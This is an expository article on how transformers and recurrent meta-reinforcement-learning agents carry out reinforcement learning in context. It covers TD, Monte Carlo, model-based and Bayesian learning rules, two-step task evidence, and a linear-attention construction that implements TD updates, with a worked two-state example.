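# How transformers carry out reinforcement learning in context

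## What in-context reinforcement learning is and what counts as finding its algorithm

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a neural network's actions or value estimates improve as its input records more experience of a task, while its weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually, an algorithm does this by adjusting the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fixed-weight kind to two 2016 papers and credit its name to Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*.

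Dark Room, one of the tasks that Laskin and colleagues used, is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal in one square. The agent starts each attempt (an episode) in the centre, sees only its own coordinates, and can take twenty steps. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do better on its twentieth attempt in a new room than on its first, even though its weights are frozen. Only the context, the record of states, actions and rewards that the network receives as input, differs between the two attempts. The network must therefore turn that record into better actions during the forward pass, which is one run of the input through its layers to an output. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation and ask which reinforcement learning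 process the fixed network carries out.

Improvement alone does not show that there is such a process. A network could store good behaviour for many training tasks and use the record only to pick the stored task most like the new one. Moeini and colleagues report this as one hypothesis about the early agents, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. Laskin and colleagues tested a transformer on a bandit, a task with a single state in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") with unknown average rewards. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still learned nearly as well as the standard bandit algorithm whose records it was trained on. Even-arm tasks were rare in training but presumably not absent, so this result weakens the task-recognition hypothesis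 but does not rule it out.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. At time $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. It then receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to a state $S_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a way of acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

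$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return from following policy $\pi$ starting in state $s$, or $\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$.

Policy evaluation estimates $v_\pi$ for a fixed policy $\pi$. Policy improvement uses those estimates to change the policy, for example by choosing the action in each state with the highest expected reward plus discounted next value. Alternating between the two can lead to the best policy. Much of the theory of in-context reinforcement learning covers only evaluation, on the grounds that control builds on it, but a proof about evaluation does not show how a network picks its actions.

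Bandits are the opposite case. They have only one state, so there is little to evaluate beyond each arm's average reward. The difficulty is exploration, because an arm that gave low rewards twice may still be the best one. The usual score is cumulative regret, $\sum_k (\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k})$, where $\mu_{a^*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_k}$ is that of the arm chosen on trial $k$. If the best arm's average reward is 0.8, each pull of an arm that averages 0.5 adds 0.3 to the regret, which stops growing once the learner settles on the best arm.

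### Four candidate learning rules

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the basic ways of estimating values by the information they need: a known model of the task, complete episodes, or single steps. Temporal-difference (TD) learning needs only single steps. After each one it makes the update

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)],$$

where $V$ is the current estimate and $\alpha$ a small step size. The bracket is the TD error, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value previously assigned to the current state. Suppose a state has value 0.5, the step brings no reward, the next state has value 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error is then $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the value rises to 0.531. One estimate has moved toward another before any final outcome is in.

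A Monte Carlo estimate does without the value of the next state. It waits for the episodes to end and averages the full returns that followed the $N(s)$ visits to a state:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{N(s)} \sum_{t:\,S_t = s} G_t .$$

Model-based methods use the record to estimate the task itself. They count how often each state led to each next state to get $\hat p(s' \mid s)$, and average the rewards in each state to get $\hat r(s)$. They then solve $V(s) = \hat r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$ or plan ahead with the same estimates.

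The Bayesian rule starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ over the possible tasks $\theta$ and reweights each task by how well it predicts the record $D$: $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)$. Posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling in bandits, then draws one task at random from these updated beliefs and acts optimally for it. This needs no separate exploration mechanism, because the draws differ widely while the record is short and so lead to different actions.

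These categories overlap. TD($\lambda$), a standard extension of TD, spreads each error back over earlier states and becomes Monte Carlo when $\lambda = 1$. In a bandit where each choice ends the episode, there is no next state, so the TD error reduces to $R - V$. A TD learner with a suitable step size then computes exactly the Monte Carlo average, so no bandit experiment can distinguish the two. A posterior sampler whose beliefs cover transitions and rewards is also model-based.

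### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are pieces of words. In most work on in-context reinforcement learning, each token holds one piece of recorded experience, such as a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. A linear map turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates all the vectors.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From each vector the layer computes three others: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ (no relation to the value function). The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the value vectors,

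$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D})},$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The exponential and the division make up the softmax. In the causal form, which most of these networks use, position $i$ draws only on itself and earlier positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this operation as a smoother in which the notion of nearness is itself learned. If the queries and keys encode the state and the value vectors carry the reward, for example, attention averages the rewards from past visits to similar states.

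The layer adds its output to the existing vector rather than overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers can use whatever earlier ones have added. Each layer also contains a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a map converts the vector at one position into action probabilities or a value estimate. The additive form is convenient for the theory because the TD rule also adds a correction to an old estimate.

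Many proofs replace softmax attention with linear attention, in which the weight is simply $q_i \cdot k_j$. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write a whole layer as

$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \tfrac{1}{n}\, P_l Z_l M (Z_l^\top Q_l Z_l),$$

where the columns of $Z_l$ are the token vectors at layer $l$ and $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. $P_l$ and $Q_l$ are learned matrices, and the fixed mask $M$ keeps the state in question from counting as part of its own evidence. Linear weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a single head can subtract as well as average, and the layer is a plain polynomial in its input. The price is realism, because language models in wide use rely mainly on softmax.

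### Four kinds of training

In training by reward, or reinforcement pretraining, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights across many tasks until its actions earn more reward or its value estimates become more accurate. The objective doesn't specify how the forward pass should achieve this. The first agents trained this way were recurrent networks, which compress the history of interaction into a running internal state.

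Algorithm distillation, a method from Laskin and colleagues, runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, saves each learning history from its poor early episodes to its good late ones, and trains a transformer to predict the actions in these histories. Because the actions improve over each history, the transformer must use a slightly better policy than the one in its context to predict them accurately.

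*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced decision pretraining, which trains a transformer to predict the optimal action for a task from the current state and a record of interactions, possibly random ones. Although the training targets contain no exploration, a network that samples actions from its predictions still explores, because a short record leaves the probability spread over several actions.

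Large language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next token of text, so any ability to learn from past choices and payoffs listed in the prompt is a by-product. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that most research on in-context reinforcement learning has used small networks trained from scratch on games or robotics. Some studies, however, give pretrained language models bandit tasks.

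The training method affects how surprising it would be to find an algorithm inside a network. Moeini and colleagues quote the criticism that these networks learn in context because they were explicitly trained on data from learning agents or experts. They accept that this may be fair for training by imitation but reject it for training by reward, where the objective doesn't prescribe a procedure. The data do matter under imitation. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer only on expert behaviour, it failed to explore and learn in most of their tasks. They also found that near-optimal learning required a context spanning two to four episodes.

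Distillation still does not show which algorithm the network runs, because the network can imitate an algorithm's actions while computing them differently. In the grid tasks, the source algorithms learned by gradient updates to their own weights, which a frozen transformer cannot do in the same way. The transformer also needed less experience than its source. This held even when the source was a single agent, provided the training histories kept only every tenth episode and so showed faster progress.

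### Can run, does run, behaves as if

A sentence such as "the transformer implements TD learning" can make any of three claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

Saying that a transformer implements TD may mean that it *can* run TD. The evidence for this is a construction, which is a set of hand-written weights and a proof that they make the network run the algorithm. Wang and colleagues give one in which each layer of a linear-attention transformer performs one round of TD updates. A construction is more informative than the classical theorems that a wide enough network can approximate any function, because those theorems don't show how the network computes its outputs. But the same paper also gives constructions for TD($\lambda$), a related method called residual gradient, and a version of TD that tracks average reward. Since a transformer can run any of these, a construction doesn't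 show which one training will produce.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the gap outside reinforcement learning. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can work out which points in a graph are connected, provided the shortest path between any two connected points is at most $3^L$ links. The model learns the real algorithm when trained mostly on graphs within that limit, but training on graphs beyond it pushes the same architecture toward a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

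The claim may instead be that a particular trained network *does* run TD. If weights that implement the algorithm have already been constructed, the direct check is to compare them with the trained weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) set this standard for supervised learning, where the context holds worked examples instead of rewards. Akyürek and colleagues had already constructed weights that perform a step of gradient descent and shown that trained transformers performed as well as models fitted that way. The 2022 paper gave a simpler construction and showed that training attention-only networks produced weights that matched it.

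Large models are too complicated for this comparison, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal vectors that track some quantity. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite those vectors as combinations of a few features. A feature that rises and falls with the TD error shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers perform a lesion, switching off the feature or an attention link, and see what the network then fails to do. The damage has to be selective to count as evidence, because breaking almost any part of a network makes it worse at something.

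Finally, the claim may be only that the network *behaves as if* it ran the algorithm, in which case the evidence is its choices. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a network a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed decision rule reproduce its action probabilities, whether or not anything inside the network represents a belief. This definition can be tested. In an ordinary bandit, for example, shuffling the order of past pulls should leave the action probabilities unchanged. Decision-pretrained transformers and two variants consistently violated such conditions, even when their performance closely tracked Thompson sampling. The tests reject exact agreement, so the networks might still roughly approximate a posterior sampler, but similar regret is weaker evidence of posterior sampling than it looks.

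A network whose behaviour fails a necessary condition of an algorithm is not running that exact algorithm, but one that passes may be running any of several. For example, with a separate estimate for each state, TD applied repeatedly to a fixed record ends at the same values as a model-based method that estimates the transitions and solves for the values. We could then tell the two methods apart only from the intermediate steps inside the network.

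## What recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agents were found to compute

The 2016 papers that began this line of research used recurrent networks, whose running internal state is a vector of activity $h$, called the hidden state:

$$h_t = g_w(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim f_w(h_t).$$

The input $x_t$ holds the current observation together with the previous action and reward, and $w$ stands for the weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such networks by reward on long series of related tasks, an approach now known as meta-reinforcement learning. (This is Jane Wang of DeepMind, not the Wang of the linear-attention construction.)

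### A second learning process in the activity

Both groups reset the hidden state at the start of each new task and preserved it between steps within an episode. Duan and colleagues also carried it over from one episode to the next within a task, and trained the network to maximise the total reward across those episodes. A network could therefore earn more reward by using its first episode in a maze to search, which shortened the later ones.

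The weights cannot store which arm or which corner of the maze is best, because the answer changes from task to task. To collect more reward, the network has to make its actions depend on what has happened so far, and only the hidden state $h$ can hold that history. Training therefore shapes $g_w$ into a learning rule. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network learns each new task by updating $h$, whereas an ordinary learner would update its weights.

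Wang and colleagues first used two-armed bandits in which each arm's chance of giving a reward was a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 of these bandits, with 100 pulls in each, then tested it on new ones with its weights frozen. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard rule that favours arms whose averages are still uncertain, but higher than that of Gittins indices, which give optimal play in bandits of this kind. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance.

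Training on reward does not always find the best strategy a network can represent. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned an average of 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins indices. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins strategy instead, it matched the Gittins score. On random tasks with ten states and five actions, their reward-trained network beat every hand-designed method tested when it had ten episodes to learn, but fell behind an optimistic form of posterior sampling when it had 100.

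The learned rule can also differ from familiar bandit algorithms. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and its exact reward revealed which arm gave 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once, then pulled the best arm four times. This rules out Thompson sampling, which samples a possible task and pulls the best arm for that task, because the eleventh arm is not the best in any task.

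### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to test whether a learner uses knowledge of where its actions lead, which bandit tasks cannot show. Each trial begins with a choice between actions A and B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but a rare transition swaps the destinations. The learner then either receives a reward in the state it reaches or does not. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) describes the original version, in which the common transition had a probability of 70%, the learner made a second choice in the state it reached, and the reward probabilities drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

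Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in b through a rare transition and receives a reward. A model-free learner learns from rewards without estimating transitions. In its simplest form it makes the update $Q(A) \leftarrow Q(A) + \alpha[r - Q(A)]$, where $Q(A)$ is its value for A, and so becomes more likely to repeat A. A model-based learner raises its value for state b instead. If common transitions have a probability of 80%, it then computes

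$$Q(A) = 0.8\,V(a) + 0.2\,V(b), \qquad Q(B) = 0.2\,V(a) + 0.8\,V(b).$$

Raising $V(b)$ by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the value of A and 0.08 to the value of B, so the agent becomes more likely to switch to B. The usual signature of model-based choice is therefore an interaction between reward and transition type. Reward makes the agent more likely to repeat its first action after a common transition and less likely to repeat it after a rare one.

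Wang and colleagues saw this signature in 2016 and examined it more closely in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018). That paper proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex much as a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network. The training algorithm they used was model-free, but when the weights were frozen, the networks from eight training runs made choices in the model-based pattern.

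These networks choose actions and also output a value estimate, which the training algorithm uses to compute prediction errors. Wang and colleagues compared the errors from one trained network with those of a model-based and a model-free algorithm. The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the model-free ones for almost none. The value output therefore reflected the structure of the task. But the errors are computed outside the network, so this comparison doesn't show how the hidden state produced the values.

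The hidden activity gave more direct evidence in other tasks. In one, only the left or the right target was rewarded, and the rewarded side swapped from time to time. Activity at the start of each trial fell into two clusters, one for each target that might currently be rewarded. After a single trial that revealed a swap, the activity moved to the other cluster, and the value estimate for the target not yet seen since the swap changed immediately.

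In another task, the payoffs changed quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues estimated the network's learning rate from its choices and found that it rose when the payoffs changed quickly. The estimated rate was also orders of magnitude higher than the step size of 0.00005 that the training algorithm used on the weights, though step sizes for weights and for values are not strictly comparable. About 37% of the units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely slowed the network's learning, which is evidence that the network used this information.

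### Simpler strategies with the same signature

Researchers had questioned the two-step signature before anyone looked for it in these networks. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several kinds of agent on the task. In the original version, planning gives almost no advantage: the best model-based agent earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free agent on 55.8%. They therefore studied a reduced version with 80% common transitions, no second choice, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped between the two states in blocks. In this version, the model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

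The reduced task also has a flaw, because the simple model-free agent shows the signature too. If the agent chooses both actions equally often, it made the right choice in four in five of its rewarded trials with a common transition, but the wrong choice in four in five of those with a rare transition. When it chooses wrongly, it usually prefers that action only weakly, so it is more likely to switch on the next trial, whatever the transition was. Akam and colleagues showed that adding a term for correct choices to the statistical analysis removes this false signature.

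That correction does not rule out two other strategies. A "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last trial's outcome and second state as a cue, and learns by model-free means which action yields the most reward after each cue. For example, it may learn to choose B after a reward in b. A "latent-state" agent tracks which second state is currently more rewarding and has a fixed action for each case. Neither agent plans using transition probabilities, but both switch actions after a rewarded rare transition. Both also collect more reward than the simple model-free agent, so a learner with enough experience has an incentive to acquire these strategies.

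Wang and colleagues acknowledged this objection in 2016, and the supplement to the 2018 paper reports a test of it. A reward-as-cue agent responds only to the previous trial, whereas the networks' choices depended on several earlier trials, as model-based choices do. The reward-as-cue strategy also fitted the choices worse and earned less. The test did not rule out the latent-state strategy, which earned about as much as the model-based one and fitted the networks' choices about equally well. A latent-state strategy would also produce clusters like those in the left-or-right task, although they come from a different experiment.

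A model-free training rule can still produce a learner that exploits the structure of its tasks and does not behave like the simple model-free rule. It is undecided whether the network plans, because the transition probabilities in the 2016 experiment were the same in every episode, so the weights could store which first action suits which rewarding state. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) removed this possibility in animal experiments by occasionally reversing the transition probabilities. After a reversal, a fixed response to the rewarding state stops working, but a learner that updates its transition model can still do well.

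Wang's group also tested planning more directly. They trained a network on a map of 32 states with fixed transitions, supplied a new arrangement of rewards as input in each episode, and allowed it five steps of computation before acting. With reward arrangements absent from training, it came close to the best possible score and beat an agent that headed for the largest reward. Its value estimates also became more accurate over the five steps. Recurrent activity can therefore support something like planning. But the weights already held the transitions and the input included the rewards, so the experiment does not show a network learning a model of its environment from its own record of interaction.

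### Why training should lead to the Bayes-optimal learner

The results so far describe particular networks on particular tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from prediction and gives a general account of what training over many tasks should produce.

Take coins with different unknown biases, where every bias is equally likely. A network sees some flips of one coin and predicts the next, and nobody tells it the bias. Among all the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, 60% continue with heads. A network that minimises its average prediction loss must therefore answer 0.6. That is also the Bayesian answer, $(n_H + 1)/(n_H + n_T + 2)$ after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails. In general, the best prediction of the next observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones is

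$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown task. The network never has to compute $p(\theta \mid x_{<t})$, because the training sequences that share a given beginning already contain the tasks in those proportions. Training does the inference in advance and leaves the network with a function from records to answers.

For actions, the result depends on the training target. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to match the action of an expert who knows the task approaches Thompson sampling, since its best answer averages the experts' actions over the tasks that remain possible. Decision pretraining, the method of Lee and colleagues for transformers, rests on similar reasoning. A network trained on reward approaches the Bayes-optimal policy instead, which by definition collects the most reward on average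 over the training tasks. In a bandit, the value of action $a$ under beliefs $b$ is then

$$Q(a \mid b) = \sum_r p(r \mid b, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid b')\,\bigr],$$

where $b'$ stands for the beliefs after seeing reward $r$. Because $b'$ appears in the formula, information has a value of its own, which explains the pull of the eleventh arm.

The theory also predicts what the hidden state should contain. To predict the next coin flip, a learner needs only the counts of heads and tails so far, so an efficient memory would move through a grid of states in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 recurrent units on coin flips and found that its activity closely resembled this grid. However, the training objective does not require the network to merge equivalent histories.

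The theory assumes that the network can represent the optimal learner and that training finds it. Training did not find the optimal learner for the 50-arm bandit of Duan and colleagues. The theory also does not cover records longer than those in training, or tasks outside the training distribution.

### Comparing a trained network with the optimal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, with data such as coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die or draws from a bell curve, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks on each task, in episodes of 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agent.

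Mikulik and colleagues compared the network with the optimal agent in two ways. In the prediction tasks, they compared the probabilities that each gave at every step. In the bandit tasks, they compared only the rewards earned, because several different policies can be optimal. Matching rewards are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than matching probabilities.

The agents' internal computations were compared by treating both agents as state machines, whose next state and output depend only on the current state and input. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be mapped to a state of A so that the transitions and outputs still agree. If each machine simulates the other, they perform equivalent computations.

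Exact simulation is too strict a test for a neural network, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small separate network to map the states of one agent to those of the other. They first reduced the recurrent state from 64 or 512 dimensions to the few that the optimal agent needs. They then measured how far the mapped states were from their targets and how much the mapping changed the output.

The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, with small errors in both states and outputs, but the networks did not always reproduce the optimal agent's outputs when the simulation was reversed. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep distinctions that the optimal agent drops. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same number of heads and tails, so they leave the optimal agent in the same state. They may leave a network in two different states, and the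 single optimal state cannot map to both.

The successful mapping from the network's states to the optimal agent's adds limited evidence beyond the behavioural result. Even untrained networks often had low state errors, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct state, from which a mapping can recover the counts. If the counts are recoverable and the network's outputs already match the optimal ones, the optimal agent will simulate the network whatever rule produced those outputs. Placing the optimal agent's state inside the network is a harder test, and the match was imperfect. Those failures are ambiguous, because the procedure set all the remaining dimensions of the network's state to their averages and may have created states that never occur naturally. The experiments are stronger evidence that the networks behave Bayes-optimally on small tasks than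 that they perform the same internal computation as the optimal agent.

### Networks small enough to read

When an agent has very few units, researchers can inspect its learning rule directly. If a single unit stores a value $V$, the whole rule can be plotted as the change in $V$ against the current $V$, with one curve for each outcome. The standard update $\Delta V = \alpha(r - V)$ gives a downward-sloping straight line that crosses zero at $V = r$. A bend in the line means the learning rate depends on the current value, and a shifted crossing point means the value settles somewhere other than the reward.

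In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks of one to four units to model how animals and humans learn from reward. These networks often outperformed classical cognitive models. Unlike meta-reinforcement-learning agents, they are trained to predict somebody else's choices rather than to earn reward themselves. The method needs only a record of choices and outcomes, so it can also describe a meta-trained agent. It would give a compact account of the agent's behaviour, which would still need checking against the agent's internal activity.

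Larger reward-trained networks can also have simple activity. When Wang and colleagues trained their 48-unit network on bandits whose two reward probabilities always summed to 1, its activity after 100 pulls lay along a single curve, ordered by which arm was more likely to give a reward. Training on independent arms, where the network has two unknown probabilities to track instead of one, produced a more complex pattern. Ortega and colleagues' theory predicts this, but the pattern alone does not show how the network updates its activity.

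### What research on transformers kept

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trace their transformer experiments back to RL². They keep its outer loop, which adjusts the weights over many tasks, and its inner loop, which learns within a task through activity alone. They replace the recurrent network with a transformer and the outer loop's reward training with decision pretraining. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites evidence for a similar division in one part of the prefrontal cortex, where learning across sessions relied on changes in synapses and learning within a session relied on recurrent activity.

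Later researchers also reused the tests, comparing transformers with Bayesian posteriors and giving the two-step task to a language model. The argument of Ortega and colleagues concerns the best possible function from records to answers, so it applies to any network that can represent that function, including a transformer.

The prediction about memory applies less readily to transformers. A recurrent network must compress its whole past into a fixed-size hidden state, so it makes sense to look there for counts or beliefs. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every recorded step and can use all of them when it acts, so it may leave part of the computation until then.

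## How an attention layer can carry out a temporal-difference update

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every recorded step, so each layer can process the whole record again. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues chose weights by hand that make each layer perform one round of TD updates.

This version of TD describes each state $s$ by a feature vector $\phi(s)$ of $d$ numbers and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(s)$. TD learns the vector $w$, which is separate from the network's frozen weights. In the simplest case, called one-hot, $\phi(s)$ has a 1 in a position reserved for $s$ and 0 everywhere else, so $w$ is a list with one value per state.

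The batch form of TD computes the errors of all $n$ recorded transitions from the same $w$ and then makes one combined update. Writing $\phi_j$ for $\phi(S_j)$ and counting rounds with $l$:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, \phi_{j-1}, \qquad \delta_j = R_j + \gamma w_l^\top \phi_j - w_l^\top \phi_{j-1}.$$

Each error $\delta_j$ changes $w$ in proportion to the features of the state that the transition left.

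### The prompt and the two matrices

The network receives the record as a matrix with one column per transition:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \phi_1 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_q \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \gamma\phi_2 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & R_2 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column except the last holds the features of the state the agent left, the discounted features of the state it reached, and the reward. The last column holds the query, the state whose value the network should estimate, and this can be any state.

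Each layer applies the linear-attention formula given earlier, $Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \tfrac{1}{n} P Z_l M (Z_l^\top Q Z_l)$, with $M$ masking out the query column as a source. The two matrices are

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \alpha \begin{bmatrix} -I & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the blocks match the three parts of a column. $P$ reads only the bottom row and writes only to the bottom row, so the features stay the same from layer to layer.

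$Q$ sets how strongly column $i$ affects column $j$. Multiplying out $Z^\top Q Z$ gives the attention weight

$$\alpha\, \phi_{i-1}^\top (\gamma \phi_j - \phi_{j-1}).$$

The next-state part of the query column is zero, which leaves $-\alpha\, \phi_{i-1}^\top \phi_q$. Apart from the sign and the step size, this is the inner product of the two states' feature vectors, which is a simple measure of their similarity.

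### How rewards become TD errors

The bottom row initially holds the rewards. If $w_0 = 0$, every state has an estimated value of zero and each TD error equals the reward for that transition, so the row holds the correct TD errors before the first layer.

Suppose the row holds the errors $\delta_i$ for the current $w_l$. The next layer adds to column $j$ the amount

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, \phi_{i-1}^\top(\gamma\phi_j - \phi_{j-1}) = (w_{l+1} - w_l)^\top (\gamma\phi_j - \phi_{j-1}).$$

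The right-hand side is the change in the TD error of transition $j$ when $w_l$ becomes $w_{l+1}$. After the layer, the row holds the TD errors for $w_{l+1}$, and the next layer can repeat the step. The same sum adds $-(w_{l+1} - w_l)^\top \phi_q$ to the query column, so the bottom entry of that column is always the negative of the current value estimate, and the network reverses the sign at the end.

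According to Theorem 1 in the paper, after $l$ layers the bottom entry of the query column equals $-w_l^\top \phi_q$, where $w_l$ is the result of $l$ batch TD updates starting from zero. The network does not store the vector $w_l$ itself, only its effects on the recorded transitions and the query.

The theorem also holds if each layer replaces $\alpha I$ with an arbitrary matrix $C_l$. The result is preconditioned TD, which rescales or mixes the features in each update and can converge faster. To check the algebra, Wang and colleagues ran the network and the TD formula on the same random prompts. After 40 layers the two differed by only about $10^{-10}$, which the researchers attribute to rounding.

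They also tested a 15-layer network of this kind on 300 random tasks with five to ten states each. Its average error fell as the context grew, although the tasks were favourable because the features could always represent the true values exactly. A longer context makes each update more accurate by averaging over more transitions, but it does not add updates, since the number of layers fixes how many there are.

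### A two-state example

Take two states with one-hot features, $\phi(A) = (1, 0)$ and $\phi(B) = (0, 1)$. The record contains a move from A to B with reward 0 and a move from B to A with reward 1. The discount is 0.5 and the step size $\alpha$ is 1. With A as the query, the prompt is

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The true values satisfy $v(A) = 0.5\,v(B)$ and $v(B) = 1 + 0.5\,v(A)$, so they are about 0.67 and 1.33. The layers approach them as follows:

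| Layers | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.219 | 0.25 | 0.906 |

In the first layer, only the move from B to A has a nonzero error. B's features do not overlap with A's, so this error gets zero attention weight in the query column and A's value stays at 0. But the first column includes B as its next state, with features discounted to 0.5, so the layer adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the bottom of that column. This 0.25 is the TD error for the move from A to B now that B is worth 0.5.

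The second layer passes half of that 0.25 to the query, and A's value rises to 0.125. With one-hot features, each layer passes reward information back by one state, so a network with few layers cannot estimate the values of states many steps from any reward. In this example, the slower-shrinking part of the error falls by a quarter per layer, and after 15 layers both values would be within about 0.013 of their true values.

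### Why this is not gradient descent

Gradient descent changes $w$ in the direction that most quickly reduces some measure of error. If that measure is the squared TD error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_j^2$, the change is proportional to $\delta_j(\phi_{j-1} - \gamma\phi_j)$, because $\delta_j$ depends on $w$ through the values of both the current state and the next one. TD treats the next state's value as a fixed target, which removes the $\gamma\phi_j$ term. Textbooks therefore call it a semi-gradient method.

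In the two-state example, the first step of true descent gives $(-0.25, 0.5)$, while TD gives $(0, 0.5)$. Descent reduces the error on the move from B to A by both raising B's value and lowering A's, so its first step moves A's value away from the truth.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why TD is generally not gradient descent on any function. If an update is the gradient of a function, the effect of one weight on the update to a second must equal the effect of the second on the update to the first. TD breaks this rule when states form a one-way cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Raising B's value changes the update to A, whose target includes B's value, but raising A's value leaves the update to B unchanged.

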